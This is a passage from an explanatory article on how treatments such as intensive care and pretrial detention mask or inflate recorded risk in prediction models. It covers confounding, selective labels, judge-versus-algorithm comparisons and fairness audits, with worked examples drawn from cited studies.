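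A model that ignores treatment would give these asthma patients a risk of 8%, because treatment has removed most of the danger to the severe cases. A new model trained only on untreated patients to fix this problem would also predict 8%, because those patients were all mild cases. Adding severity to the model wouldn't recover the true risk of 20% either, because the records contain no severe cases that went without intensive care.

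Confounding of this kind appears in PREDICT, a New Zealand model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, whose features include whether the patient takes blood pressure drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of one woman who smokes. Her estimated risk was 11% if she took the drugs and 8% if she did not. They think the most likely reason is that people who take the drugs have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but is not included in the model. A doctor who mistook the 8% for her risk after stopping the drugs might take her off a treatment that protects her.

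Studies of intensive care have also produced contradictory results. *Mortality estimates among adult patients with severe acute respiratory infections* covers patients at two Arizona hospitals. Those in intensive care had 5.7 times the odds of dying within 30 days, and 7.4 times after statistical adjustment. The researchers tested factors such as age, sex and chronic illness, but had no direct measure of how ill each patient was on arrival, so the most likely explanation is that doctors had sent the sickest patients to intensive care. MDedge's *ICU care improves survival without raising costs* reports on a study of pneumonia patients that adjusted for many patient, disease and hospital differences. The study estimated 30-day death rates of 14.8% in intensive care and 20.5% on general wards.

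The Japanese study *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients* suggests that adjustment may leave some confounding. It compared pneumonia patients on ventilators in intensive care with those in high-dependency units, which offer a lower level of care. Among patients matched on recorded characteristics, the death rate was 7.2 points lower in intensive care. The study then compared patients by where they lived, which should have little to do with how ill they were. Of those who lived nearer to a hospital that used intensive care heavily, 69% went to intensive care on the first day, compared with 34% of the others. This comparison gave a death rate 10.1 points lower in intensive care. The larger reduction fits the idea that the patients doctors sent to intensive care were sicker in ways the records missed, although the margins of error overlap.

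Confounding can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. If the doctors in the invented example had reserved intensive care for the mild cases, 2% of the treated patients and 32% of the untreated ones would have died. Intensive care would then seem to save 30 lives in 100, twice its average benefit. Similarly, the two explanations for the Pittsburgh pattern, intensive treatment and milder illness, would both lower the recorded risk of asthma patients.

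### Would clinicians notice?

The death counts above assume that the hospital follows the scores. But a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia could ignore an asthma patient's low score. The Pittsburgh doctors did question the asthma rule before anyone used it on patients.

Call workers at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline provide some evidence that people can catch a model's errors. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, and for the highest-risk cases they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a technical fault that had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so some workers saw a wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to go against it.

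These workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case. When past treatment causes the error, the inputs are correct and the score matches doctors' experience, because they have seen their asthma patients recover. The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, but the model had learned from outcomes that earlier investigations may have changed. The results therefore don't show whether workers can spot an error that comes from those outcomes.

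This kind of error may be hard to notice in a single case. An asthma patient's score of 6.5% instead of 7.6% would hardly alarm anyone, and in a model with 46 features the doctor would see only the total score. According to Caruana and colleagues, the Pittsburgh project did not recognize the similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, even though it had readable rules to inspect.

People can misinterpret even a readable model. The review *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize, and warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults. The model gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably because it also included respiratory diseases that smoking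 can cause, so part of the harm from smoking was counted under those diseases. The researchers warned against reading the result as causal, but policymakers at first concluded that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

Clinicians in one experiment did not reliably correct bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases of people with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's illness (HealthDay, 2023). They became more accurate with standard AI models and less accurate with systematically biased ones. Written cases leave out the physical examination and the colleagues who might raise doubts. But doctors can in principle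 check a diagnosis at the time, whereas a forecast can only be checked later, so errors in a risk score may be harder to catch.

People may also be less likely to correct scores that are too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human error made some recommended sentences too harsh or too lenient. Judges tended to discount the ones that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow the ones that were too lenient in cases of violent offences. When a treatment works, masking makes scores too low, so the patient who needs help gets no warning flag and a busy doctor has less reason to look again.

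Some systems give clinicians no chance to overrule the score. In 2018 Britain introduced the Transplant Benefit Score, which offers donated livers to the patients whose survival it expects a transplant to improve most. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that patients with liver cancer rarely received offers through the model in its first three years, not counting a suspension during the pandemic. These patients left the waiting list because of death or deterioration 1.58 times as often as patients with chronic liver disease alone. Adding cancer to simulated patients lowered their chance of an offer, because the model predicted that cancer would improve their survival without a transplant.

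Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data, and that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The cause was therefore probably different from the masking in the invented hospital, though past treatment may have contributed too. NHS Blood and Transplant found few recorded deaths after two years on the list, because by then most patients had died, left the list or received a liver. It warned that estimates of survival without a transplant might be unreliable.

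The scheme's regression models were simple enough to inspect, but the error lasted until a revision in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people missed it because each model looked reasonable on its own, and the contradiction appeared only when someone ran the same simulated patients through both models. Follow-up studies had found that the scheme saved more lives overall than the one it replaced, so a count of total deaths would not have exposed the problem.

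## How does detention change the offending that risk tools predict?

Detention before trial can distort a risk score in either direction, unlike intensive care in the invented hospital. It can lower the recorded risk while it lasts and raise it afterwards. How much of each effect a tool learns depends on when its developers start and stop counting offences.

The judge's question is more definite. American law once allowed detention mainly to ensure that defendants came to trial. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, report that the federal courts and at least 40 states now also consider public safety. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants*, describes the relevant risk as the risk that a defendant will commit crime "if he remains at liberty pending trial", which is the untreated risk if detention is the treatment.

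### Three effects on one column

Jail stops people from missing court and from committing most offences while they are there. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and judges detain people in the hope of achieving it.

Jail can also change how people behave afterwards. After a few days in jail, someone could lose a job or a place in a shelter. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021), Dobbie and Yang estimate that people lose almost $30,000 in earnings and social benefits when they are detained before trial. Detained defendants are more likely to plead guilty, often because a plea gets them out sooner, and a conviction makes it harder to find work.

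Finally, jail shortens the time in which police could record a new offence. Incapacitation during those days benefits the public when it prevents a burglary, but the developer has no evidence from them of how the person would have behaved outside.

Suppose that 35% of a group of defendants would reoffend within two years if judges released them at once, and that their chance of offending is the same every day. The chance of getting through t days at liberty without an offence is then 0.65^(t/730). Now suppose that they spend the first 200 days in jail, the median time between the bail hearing and trial in the Pennsylvania data used in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail* (Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman, 2016). If developers count two years from arrest, these defendants have only 530 days in which to reoffend, and 1 − 0.65^(530/730) = 27% of them will. Their recorded risk has fallen by 8 percentage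 points, though jail has not changed their behaviour.

If jail also makes them offend more often after release, the recorded risk goes back up. The last column below assumes their daily rate rises by 38%, a figure chosen so that the effects cancel at exactly two years.

| Time counted from arrest | Released at once | Held 200 days, same behaviour afterwards | Held 200 days, 38% higher rate afterwards |
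|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| 2 years | 35% | 27% | 35% |
| 5 years | 66% | 62% | 73% |

Jail had the same effect on these people throughout, but someone comparing the first and last columns would conclude after one year that it reduces reoffending, after two years that it makes no difference, and after five years that it does harm.

Developers can avoid the lost time by starting the two years on the day each person gets out. With the 38% higher rate, 45% of the detained group would then reoffend, compared with 35% of those released at once. This label (the outcome a model learns to predict) leaves out incapacitation and keeps the full after-effect of jail. It also requires two years of records after every release. If the data stops on a fixed date, people who were detained longer may again be followed for less time.

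### Counting detained people as law-abiding

The simplest mistake is to record a zero for everyone without a new arrest, including people who were in jail the whole time. Dobbie and Yang report that about 38% of felony defendants in the 75 largest American counties in 2009 stayed in jail, nearly all because they had not paid bail. Of those released, 16% had a new arrest within a year. If the detained defendants spent that year in jail and were counted as zeros, the recorded rate for all defendants would be 0.62 × 16%, or about 10%.

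If everyone had been released, the offending rate could have been anywhere from 10% (if none of the detained people had offended) to 48% (if all of them had). Coding detained people as non-offenders assumes the lowest possible rate. The error is larger for groups that judges detain more often, so a model can learn to treat the features that worry judges most as signs of low risk, as the pneumonia model may have done with asthma.

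Dropping the detained people from the data produces the selective labels problem instead. The 16% is then the true rate only for defendants whom the courts released. Another option is to count the days each person spent out of jail and estimate a daily rate of offending. This includes everyone who was out for any time, but it assumes that people in jail would have offended at the same rate as similar people outside. If judges notice danger signs that are missing from the records, the estimate for people in jail will be too low.

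### What strict and lenient judges reveal

Most of the good evidence on how detention changes offending comes from comparing similar defendants who were assigned stricter or more lenient bail judges. Some courts assign these judges roughly at random, so the assignment affects a defendant's chance of detention but is unrelated to the defendant's character. Simply comparing detained and released defendants can't show the effect of jail, because judges try to detain the people most likely to offend.

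Gupta and colleagues studied money bail, the cash that a defendant must put up to get out of jail, using about 203,000 cases from Philadelphia and 57,000 from Pittsburgh, filed between 2010 and 2015. For each Philadelphia defendant, they measured how often the judge required money bail in other cases, compared with the rest of the court. When one judge required it 10 percentage points more often than another, the stricter judge's defendants were about 5.9 points more likely to get money bail and 0.36 points more likely to be convicted. Since the judges differed only in how they set bail, the extra convictions must come from the extra bail. Each additional bail order therefore raised the chance of conviction by 0.36 ÷ 5.9, or about 6 points.

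In a plain comparison, defendants with money bail were convicted only 1.4 percentage points more often than the others. Adjusting for the offence and other recorded facts raised the difference to 4.3 points, which is closer to the estimate from the judge comparison but still below it.

The method depends on two further assumptions. The judge must affect later events only through the bail decision, which is plausible in Philadelphia because bail judges there don't handle the rest of the case. A lenient judge must also release everyone a strict judge would release. The results apply only to defendants on whom judges would disagree. If every judge would detain a man charged with murder, his case contributes nothing to the estimate.

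### Do later offences cancel out the prevented ones?

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the same method on court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami. They found that detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime overall. Dobbie and Yang's review breaks down the later, published estimates, which cover more than 400,000 defendants arrested between 2007 and 2014. Detention lowered the chance of missing court by 15.6 percentage points and the chance of a new arrest before the case ended by 18.9 points, but raised the chance of a new arrest afterward by 12.1 points.

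A University of New Mexico report, *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, quotes other estimates from the same research, with a fall of 13.4 points before the case ends and a rise of 15.0 points afterwards. According to the quoted passage, these effects "nearly exactly offset each other for the marginal defendant". Adding the two effects gives a net fall of 6.8 points on the first set of figures and a net rise of 1.6 on the second. Neither net figure is exact, because police can arrest the same person in both periods. It is safer to conclude that the two effects are similar in size than that detention raises or lowers total offending.

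Leslie and Pope (2017), in *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in New York by comparing arraignment judges in nearly a million criminal cases. They found that detained defendants had fewer new arrests while their cases were open, but an increase in reoffending in the two years after the case mostly cancelled this out. Detention also led to more convictions, with an increase of 13 percentage points among felony defendants, close to the 14 points in Philadelphia and Miami.

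Gupta and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that money bail raised the yearly chance of a new charge by a net 0.7 percentage points, mostly for misdemeanours. Their long follow-up probably explains part of the difference. They counted every calendar year from the first charge until 2015, so many defendants spent more of that period released than in jail. In the worked example, the same jail term looked beneficial after one year and harmful after five.

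But Gupta and colleagues also studied a different treatment, money bail, and about half of the Philadelphia defendants who were given it paid and went home. They estimate that money bail raised the chance of detention by about 17.5 points. If bail affects reoffending only through detention, 0.7 points per bail order means roughly 4 points a year for each person jailed because of bail. They point out that raising the money may itself do harm. However, a later reform in Philadelphia, cited by Dobbie and Yang, suggests that money alone matters little. The city sharply reduced its use of money bail without changing how many people it released, and missed court dates and new crimes among released defendants did not rise significantly.

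The 0.7 estimate is uncertain. In Philadelphia alone, Gupta and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. It became statistically significant only when they added Pittsburgh, where the assignment of judges depended partly on where and when police made the arrest, and where they found signs that the assignment was not random.

In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) compared hundreds of thousands of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. After adjusting for the bail amount, the offence, criminal history and personal characteristics, they found that detained defendants were more likely than released defendants to commit crimes later. A second analysis, based on the timing of cases, supported a causal effect. They also found that studies with fewer adjustments overstate the harm, because some of the difference between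 detained and released people existed before the arrest.

*The Benefits of Early Release from Pretrial Detention*, an interview published by APPR, an American project on pretrial policy, describes a comparison of people who had spent at least seven days in jail with similar people who had spent less than one. A new arrest was 39% more likely after the longer stay, and a missed hearing 31% more likely. These larger effects call for caution, because some of the increase is confounding if judges kept people longer for reasons missing from the records. The increase in missed hearings also seems to contradict the 15.6-point fall in Philadelphia and Miami, but people can't miss a hearing while they are in jail, only after release.

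Harris County's 2017 change to its misdemeanour bail rules later provided a larger test. Heaton and other researchers examined 517,000 cases from 2015 to May 2022. *Misdemeanor bail reforms in Harris County, Texas had a positive impact* (2022) reports that releases within 24 hours rose by 13% and new prosecutions over the three years after arrest fell by 6%. These results are consistent with jail causing more crime after release than it prevents during detention, at least for minor offences. But prosecutions also depend on police and prosecutors, and the pandemic disrupted the work of both during those years.

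The studies agree that pretrial detention raises later offending and disagree mainly about its total effect. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in how long researchers followed people and which treatment they studied. The evidence on prison terms is less consistent. Gupta and colleagues cite Mueller-Smith's finding that each year of incarceration raised criminal activity after release by 4 to 7 points per quarter. But Loeffler and Nagin's review (2022) found that on average incarceration neither raised nor lowered later crime. The exception was pretrial detention, which was consistently linked to more offending, though Loeffler called this finding preliminary. One possible reason for the difference is that pretrial detention can cause a conviction, which people sentenced to prison already have.

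### Why detention might raise later offending

Dobbie and Yang report that detention made defendants 9.4 points less likely to have a formal job three to four years later, a fall of about a quarter. People without work may turn to crime. But only 32% of the people detained in Philadelphia and Miami had a formal job in the year before their arrest, so losing that job can't explain the effect for most of them. A conviction could affect many more by making it harder to find a formal job.

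More time in prison after the trial seems unlikely to explain the increase in rearrests, since detention had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on prison time. Many detained people plead guilty, receive a sentence equal to the time they have already spent in jail, and go home. Some of the increase may reflect more arrests rather than more crime, if police pay more attention to people with a new conviction. Dobbie and Yang call rearrest an imperfect proxy for criminal activity.

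### How much these effects could shift a score

The gap formula from the invented hospital also applies to detention. Here e(x) is the share of people detained, and the benefit is negative where detention raises the risk. If the Philadelphia and Miami estimates applied to a group in which 38% were detained, as in the national figures, the records would understate the group's rate of new arrests before trial by 0.38 × 18.9, or about 7 percentage points. They would overstate the rate afterwards by 0.38 × 12.1, or nearly 5 points.

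These are only illustrations, because the formula requires the average effect on everyone whom judges detained, and the studies estimate the effect on borderline cases. Dobbie and Yang classify about 13% of defendants as borderline, mostly people charged with misdemeanours and nonviolent offences. Compared with them, someone with a long record and no job might suffer less lasting damage from jail, while someone whom every judge would detain, and who then spends a year in jail, might suffer more.

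### The safer group that looks more dangerous

When detention raises later offending, a risk tool can learn to recommend detention because of the offending it caused. In an invented example, judges detain 80% of the 1,000 defendants in group D and 20% of the 1,000 in group E. We count new offences for two years from the day each person is back in the community. As in the hospital example, we assume no confounding, so the detained and released people within each group are alike.

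| | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 800 | 200 |
| Reoffenders among them | 360 (45%) | 90 (45%) |
| Released | 200 | 800 |
| Reoffenders among them | 60 (30%) | 280 (35%) |
| Recorded risk | 42% | 37% |
| Risk if judges release everyone | 30% | 35% |

The tool learns that D is the riskier group, with a recorded risk of 42% compared with 37% for E. If all the defendants had gone free, D would have been the safer group. Detention adds 15 points to the risk of each detained person in D, and judges detained 80% of the group, so it adds 12 points to the group's recorded risk. It adds only 2 points to E's. D would look safer than E in the records if judges had detained fewer than about 47% of its members.

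Suppose the jail has room for 1,000 of these 2,000 people. Under the judges' usual practice, 790 people reoffend after release. If the court follows the tool and detains all of D and none of E, 800 do. If it detains all of E and none of D, 750 do. Detaining E's members also prevents more crime while they are held, because they offend more often when free. If the court releases everyone, 650 people reoffend, but detention then prevents no crime, so these counts aren't enough to decide how many people to detain.

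Many people from the safer group can still be detained, because American defendants are typically in jail before trial for not paying money bail (Albright 2025). According to Dobbie and Yang, a typical amount is $10,000, and the people detained in Philadelphia and Miami earned an average of $4,524 a year in formal jobs. The share of a group that is detained can therefore depend as much on its members' money as on how dangerous they are, and a model without information about bail will attribute the whole difference between groups to their features.

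The way developers count could also reverse the ranking. If the detained people had stayed in jail for the full two years, and the developers had counted the two years from arrest and coded them as not having offended, group D's recorded risk would be 0.2 × 30% = 6% and group E's would be 0.8 × 35% = 28%. The tool would then rank the groups correctly but show E as nearly five times as risky as D.

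### What the tools count

The Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Utah trial, predicts three outcomes during the pretrial period, which ends with the case. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* considers the same outcomes for Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Inkpen, Silver and colleagues (2024) note in *Examining the Patterns of Pretrial Rearrest in a Large Southeastern County* that the pretrial period can last less than a day or go on for years.

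When a tool predicts new arrests before a case ends, the outcome depends on how quickly the courts work. If 16% of released defendants would be arrested again within a year, and the daily rate is constant, only about 1.4% would be arrested again during a 30-day case, compared with 9% during a 200-day case. Any feature that is more common in slow cases, such as a complicated charge, will look like a sign of risk unless the developers account for how long each person was free.

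Detention also shortens cases by encouraging guilty pleas. Someone who pleads guilty after three weeks in jail, goes home and commits a burglary a month later has a clean pretrial record, because the case was already over. A pretrial label can therefore reflect the crime that detention prevents while missing the crime it causes after the case ends. A label that counts offences for two years from release has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the time in jail, when detention was preventing crime. This difference alone could lead two tools for predicting "new criminal activity" to rank the same defendants differently.

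The effect of detention also depends on which event counts as reoffending. *Pretrial Detention, Pretrial Release, Public Safety* (Smith, 2022) lists new complaints, arrests, prosecutions and convictions among the measures that researchers use. Detention directly affects convictions. If police arrest two people for the same new offence and a judge detains only one of them, the detained person is more likely to be convicted, and so more likely to count as a reoffender under a label based on convictions.

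Detention can also change the features a tool uses. The chapter *Pretrial Detention and Bail* attributes most of the extra convictions to guilty pleas by defendants whose charges prosecutors would otherwise have dropped. Those convictions stay on a person's record, so at the next arrest, a tool that counts past convictions will give a higher score to someone who couldn't pay bail the first time than to someone who could, even if the two behaved the same way. A tool that counts missed court dates has the opposite bias, because the person who stayed in jail had no chance to miss one.

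## What goes wrong when such outcomes are used to compare groups, or to compare algorithms with people?

Researchers also use recorded outcomes to judge how well doctors or judges decide and whether a score treats two groups alike. They usually treat each decision as a forecast. Sending a patient to intensive care counts as predicting death, and jailing a defendant counts as predicting a missed court date or a new offence. The researchers then compare the forecast with what happened. If the decision changed the outcome, this comparison gives the wrong result, mainly by counting decisions that worked as mistakes.

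### Marking the doctors

In the invented hospital, doctors sent 900 asthma patients to intensive care, and 855 of them survived. Judging the doctors by the recorded outcomes would count those 855 admissions as needless and only the admissions of the 45 patients who died as correct.

Without intensive care, 20% of asthma patients die, so 180 of the 900 would have died on the ward. If intensive care never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the 45 who died in intensive care would also have died on the ward, and the treatment saved the other 135.

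| | Would have died on the ward | Would have survived on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Died in intensive care | 45 | 0 |
| Survived in intensive care | 135 | 720 |

The test therefore counts 135 rescues as mistakes. The only decisions it counts as correct are the 45 that did the patient no good.

Imai and colleagues name these groups in their work on bail. A "safe" defendant would not be rearrested whatever the judge decided, a "preventable" one would be rearrested only if released, and a "hopeless" one would be rearrested either way. A "backlash" defendant would be rearrested only if the judge set cash bail. Nobody can sort individuals into these groups, because nobody sees both outcomes for one person. Liu and colleagues point out that even the size of each group is unknown without a further assumption. The usual assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the treatment never causes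 the bad outcome. If infections caught in intensive care had killed all 45 patients who died there, the treatment would have saved 180 people and killed 45. The net saving would still be 135, and 720 patients would still have survived on the ward.

A better treatment makes the doctors look worse on this test. The test would have counted 180 correct decisions if intensive care had been useless, because 180 of the 900 would have died, and none if intensive care had saved everyone.

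Better selection has the same effect. If intensive care kills nobody, the 1,000 asthma patients consist of 150 whom it would save, 50 who would die with or without it and 800 who would live with or without it. We can compare two hypothetical doctors who can tell these patients apart.

| Who goes to intensive care | Sent and died ("correct") | Sent and survived ("needless") | Not sent and died ("missed") | All deaths |
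|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 150 it would save | 0 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| The 50 who would die anyway | 50 | 0 | 150 | 200 |

In the records, all of the first doctor's decisions to treat look wrong and all of the second doctor's look right, even though four times as many of the second doctor's patients die.

Suppose the hospital compares its doctors with the model it trained on the records, and the model recommends intensive care for none of the 1,000 asthma patients. Scored against the recorded deaths, the model is right about the 935 patients who survived. The doctors are right about only 125, the 45 who died in intensive care and the 80 who survived on the ward. If the hospital then followed the model, 200 asthma patients would die instead of 65.

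Counting correct forecasts is crude, because it gives a missed death the same weight as an unnecessary stay in intensive care. Giving missed deaths more weight helps the doctors but doesn't remove the bias. On the recorded outcomes, the doctors had 855 needless treatments and 20 missed deaths, while the model had 0 and 65, so the doctors do better only if a missed death counts for more than 19 needless treatments. Judged by what would have happened without intensive care, the doctors had 720 needless treatments and 20 missed deaths, while the model had 0 and 200, so a missed death needs to count for only more than 4.

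### Judges and an algorithm in New York

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. If detentions were judged by missed court dates, every detention would count as needless, even that of someone who was about to flee.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) avoided this error in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about 74% of whom were released before trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the main outcome was missing court, which the paper calls "crime" for short. The researchers trained their algorithm on the released defendants and treated the outcomes of the jailed ones as missing.

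They then compared the algorithm with the judges in two ways. One started with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 83% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, if it had picked the extra people from the defendants the lenient judges released, starting with those at highest predicted risk. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because it only adds detentions to those the lenient judges had already ordered.

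The other comparison let the algorithm rank everybody, so it released some people whom judges had jailed. To estimate how those people would have behaved, the researchers used the outcomes of released defendants with the same recorded features. At the judges' release rate, missed court dates fell by about 25%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people without more missed court dates.

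Both comparisons assume that jail reduces a person's chance of the bad outcome to zero. "The causal effect of jail on flight risk, though, is known", the researchers write. In the notation of the invented hospital, Y(1) = 0 for every defendant, so only Y(0) needs to be predicted.

This assumption is safe for court dates missed before trial, and nearly as safe for new arrests before trial, apart from offences committed in jail. It fails for offending after release, which detention seems to increase. Kleinberg and colleagues count re-arrests only until the case ends, so their totals omit any later offences that detention causes.

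Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation doesn't count new arrests after a case closes. Dobbie and Yang's estimate for Philadelphia and Miami, that jail raises the chance of such an arrest by 12.1 percentage points, gives a rough idea of how many it misses. One simulated policy would warn judges who were about to release a very risky defendant. At one threshold, a court that obeyed every warning would jail 29 more people per 1,000 defendants and prevent about 13 missed court dates. If the 12.1-point estimate applied to those 29, three or four more of them would be arrested after their case closed. Another policy would rank all defendants and jail 42% fewer people. It would keep about 110 more people per 1,000 out of jail, which by the same estimate would prevent about 13 later arrests. Leaving out these arrests makes the first policy look better than it is and the second look worse. For the policy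 that keeps the jail population the same size, the omission matters only if jail does more lasting damage to some people than to others.

These figures are loose, since Dobbie and Yang's estimate comes from borderline defendants in two other cities.

Kleinberg and colleagues worried more about confounding, because judges see things that the records leave out. They tested an extreme case in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would certainly have missed court. Ranking by the algorithm still kept 58% of the reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the reduction in the jail population. This is a strong answer to the objection that judges know something the algorithm does not. But the test changes only the assumption about what jailed people would have done if free, and still assumes that jail results in zero offences.

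The researchers also treat "released" as a single condition, although many of those defendants had to pay bail, and some will have spent days in jail first. They do recognize the wider problem. In a footnote, they cite a warning from Bushway and Smith (2007) that follows the same logic as the asthma rule. If judges sent all young offenders to a programme that worked, the records could show little link between youth and offending.

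### Newer comparisons

Other studies of judges and algorithms often assume that a decision can hide the outcome but not change it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In that setting, researchers see misconduct only for some defendants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the assumption as Y = Z·Y*, where Y* is the outcome of interest and Z is 1 if the decision lets anyone see it. The paper allows for a judge who knows more than the algorithm, in which case the data give only a range of possible answers. It has no term for a decision that changes Y* itself.

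In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared decisions made by judges alone, by judges with a risk score, and by the score alone. They used a trial that gave judges the score in randomly chosen cases, and they evaluated each decision against the outcome the defendant would have had without cash bail. A judge whose bail decision kept a defendant out of trouble is therefore counted as correct. The score did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a large language model made decisions less accurate.

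This result and that of Kleinberg and colleagues could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two teams tested different algorithms and asked different questions. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether a flexible model trained on several hundred thousand cases could rank defendants better than judges do. The trial's researchers tested whether a simple published score, used as a decision rule, would make fewer mistakes. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews the wider evidence and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

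Grading decisions by the untreated outcome still ignores what the treatment achieves. A doctor gets the same credit for sending a patient to intensive care whether the treatment will save the patient or the patient will die anyway. Imai and colleagues built their triage score to distinguish these cases. An institution first states how good or bad each decision would be for people in each of the four groups. The researchers then estimate how much value a judge produces on average, with or without a score.

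Nobody knows how large the groups are. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem with a restriction called additivity, under which the value of a decision is one amount for the outcome that happens plus another for the outcome that would have happened otherwise. In the hospital example, a penalty for each patient who would have survived on the ward can be calculated from the ward's death rate alone, which gives 720 patients, and a penalty for each death in intensive care from the death rate there, which gives 45. Additivity rules out an extra penalty for patients whom the treatment killed, which would require knowing which of the 45 they were.

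The method also needs data without hidden confounding. Utah offered unusually good conditions because judges made the first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police officer's written account of each arrest. In cases where the tool would have recommended release but judges had not seen its advice, 14.0% of the defendants given cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released. The correction is needed because this difference could mean that judges recognized the riskier people, or that bail and the jail time that followed made them riskier. According to Imai and colleagues, taking both outcomes into account leads to substantively different conclusions about which decisions are good.

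### Unequal treatment, unequal scores

By the gap formula, a group's recorded risk is its untreated risk u minus the masking e·b, so two groups with the same untreated risk get the same score only if their masking is equal. The group treated more often looks safer if the treatment helps and more dangerous if it harms.

The invented rates in this table are the same for both groups in each row, apart from the share treated.

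| Treatment and outcome | Risk without it → with it | Recorded risk, more treated group | Recorded risk, less treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, death (90% and 50% treated) | 20% → 5% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Detention, offences before the case ends (80% and 20% detained) | 20% → 0% | 4% | 16% |
| Detention, offences in the two years after release (80% and 20% detained) | 30% → 45% | 42% | 33% |

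Which group is harmed depends on what the institution does with a high score. In the hospital, a high score brings care, so the group that doctors used to neglect would gain priority over the group they used to look after. Patients in the second group are in just as much danger as those in the first, but their lower scores would lead doctors to underestimate it, even if some people might accept the change as compensation for past neglect. In a court that counts offences after release, a high score brings detention, so judges would detain the group they already detained most often even more.

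Two groups can also be treated at the same rate but benefit differently. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that offers a tutor to boys and girls alike, without knowing that the tutor helps only the boys. The tutoring then makes the boys' records look better, even if the boys were as likely as the girls to fail without it.

A fairness audit that uses recorded outcomes can count the effect of treatment as model error. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 asthma patients like those in the table's first row, and a perfect model flags exactly the 200 in each group who would die without intensive care. Assume again that the treatment kills nobody. In the group where 90% received it, 135 of the flagged patients survive and are counted as false alarms, which is 14.4% of the group's 935 survivors. In the group where 50% received it, 75 flagged patients survive, which is 8.6% of 875 survivors.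 The model made no mistakes, but its measured false alarm rate is much higher in the group that was treated more often.

When a model's error rates differ between groups only on recorded outcomes, trying to remove that difference can create a real one. Coston and colleagues showed this in simulated data where two groups had the same untreated risk and the same response to treatment, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other received it. In both groups, their model gave an average score of 0.50 to people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment. Among people whose recorded outcome was bad, the average was 0.42 in the more treated group and 0.44 in the less treated one. The researchers then applied a standard correction that adjusts scores until the error rates on recorded outcomes match. This closed the recorded gap, but among people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment,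 the average score was now 0.42 in the more treated group and 0.36 in the less treated one. Because treatment helped, the correction hurt the group that had already received less of it.

Coston and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, groups that are equal on recorded outcomes must be equal on untreated outcomes. For the overall rate of bad outcomes, the masking e·b has to be the same in both groups. For error rates, the conditions are longer and even less likely to hold. Masking could be equal by coincidence, but there is no reason to expect it where institutions treat one group more readily than another at the same risk.

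### The hotline calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues then used records from the county's child-abuse hotline. The outcome was whether the hotline received another call about the family within six months. Each call had more than 1,000 features, including the type of allegation, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and the family's history with the courts, child welfare and mental health services.

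The researchers trained one model on all the calls to estimate the risk under current care, and another only on calls that the county had not investigated to estimate the risk without an investigation. On the recorded outcomes, the model trained on all calls looked better, and the other seemed to overestimate the risk. This is expected if investigations help, because the recorded outcomes include families whose risk an investigation had already reduced. When the researchers adjusted for this, the ranking reversed. The model trained on all calls underestimated the risk for investigated families, while the other model's predictions matched the estimated rates.

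The adjustment relies on the untestable assumption that the records contain whatever led workers to investigate some families and not others. The workers' danger ratings make this more plausible here than in most datasets, but a worker may still hear something in a caller's voice and not write it down.

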